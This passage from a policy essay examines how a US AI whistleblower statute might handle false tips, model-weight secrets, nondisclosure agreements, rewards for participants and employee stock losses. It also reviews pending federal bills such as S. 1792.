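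### False reports and stolen secrets

Large rewards attract bad tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 fiscal year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. An AI agency would need staff to sort tips quickly, because a genuine tip might concern a training run that finishes that week.

A false report could do damage if it led to an order stopping a run, and a competitor or an angry former employee might gain a lot by lying. A tip should therefore normally lead to an inspection first. Inspectors could check whether the run complied with its license while letting it continue, and could halt it if the records supported the tip. The statute should protect people who are honestly mistaken and punish those who knowingly lie.

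Whistleblowers might also expose secrets about models. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already protects a person who gives a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation, but not a person who gives it to a newspaper. An AI statute should keep this rule but exclude model weights, because an employee who copied a dangerous model onto a drive as evidence would create the risk the law is meant to prevent. She could instead tell inspectors where the weights are and let them collect the evidence.

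Confidentiality agreements can frighten employees even when a court would not enforce them. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the bill. The SEC forbids companies to use such agreements to stop people from contacting it, and an AI agency should have a similar rule. The agency should also be able to fine a company just for asking someone to sign one, because an employee who believes the agreement is valid may stay silent.

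The statute should also protect employees who report violations internally, because a manager can stop a training run faster than an agency can. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation did not cover an employee who had complained only to his own company.

### Participants and shareholders

The best witness to a violation may be someone who took part in it. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at UBS, went to prison for helping a client evade tax, then received $104 million from the Internal Revenue Service in 2012 for exposing the bank's wider scheme. Many people find such payments offensive, but prosecutors might never learn about a secret training run if everyone who worked on it were ineligible for a reward.

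An engineer who worked on an illegal training run under orders should be able to collect a reduced award. A manager who planned the run should get nothing, because otherwise people could profit by arranging a violation and then reporting it. The False Claims Act works roughly this way. A judge can reduce the share of a whistleblower who planned and initiated the fraud, and a whistleblower convicted for taking part gets no share. The leniency rules for voluntary reports should decide whether a participant also escapes prosecution.

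Many AI employees hold stock in their companies, so reporting a violation could cost them far more than their salaries. Suppose an engineer owns $10 million of stock and expects her report to reduce its value by 60 percent, a loss of $6 million. Even the smallest award on a $365 million penalty would be about six times that loss. But she would come out ahead on average only if her chance of receiving the award exceeded about 16 percent, and she might wait years for the money.

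The company might also threaten to take away an employee's stock. In 2024, reporters revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees that they could lose vested equity if they refused to sign agreements not to criticize the company. OpenAI apologized and dropped the terms. An AI statute should count it as retaliation when a company cancels an employee's stock or excludes her from a sale open to other employees. It should not protect an employee who secretly sells stock before reporting, because insider trading law rightly forbids her to pass the loss to a buyer who does not know about the violation.

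### What the proposals contain

None of the main federal proposals combines citizen suits with whistleblower rewards. S. 1792 would protect whistleblowers without paying them. The Center for AI Policy's July 2024 action plan came closest to a reward program, calling for whistleblower protections that respected trade secrets and might include compensation. The center's 2024 model act and the 2023 Hawley–Blumenthal framework would both let injured people sue developers for damages, but these would not be citizen suits because the plaintiffs would be recovering their own losses.

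S. 2938 and Romney's S. 5616 appear to rely on the government alone for enforcement. The summary from Sanders and Casar describes the new department's tasks and the penalties for violations, but seems to include nothing for insiders who might report violations. The sponsors could fill much of this gap by adding the text of S. 1792 when they reintroduce their bill.

Whistleblower protection has wide support by the standards of AI legislation. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate labor committee to back S. 1792, but Legisletter still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list of AI bills, showed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent. S. 1792 will lapse in January with the other pending bills unless Congress passes it first.
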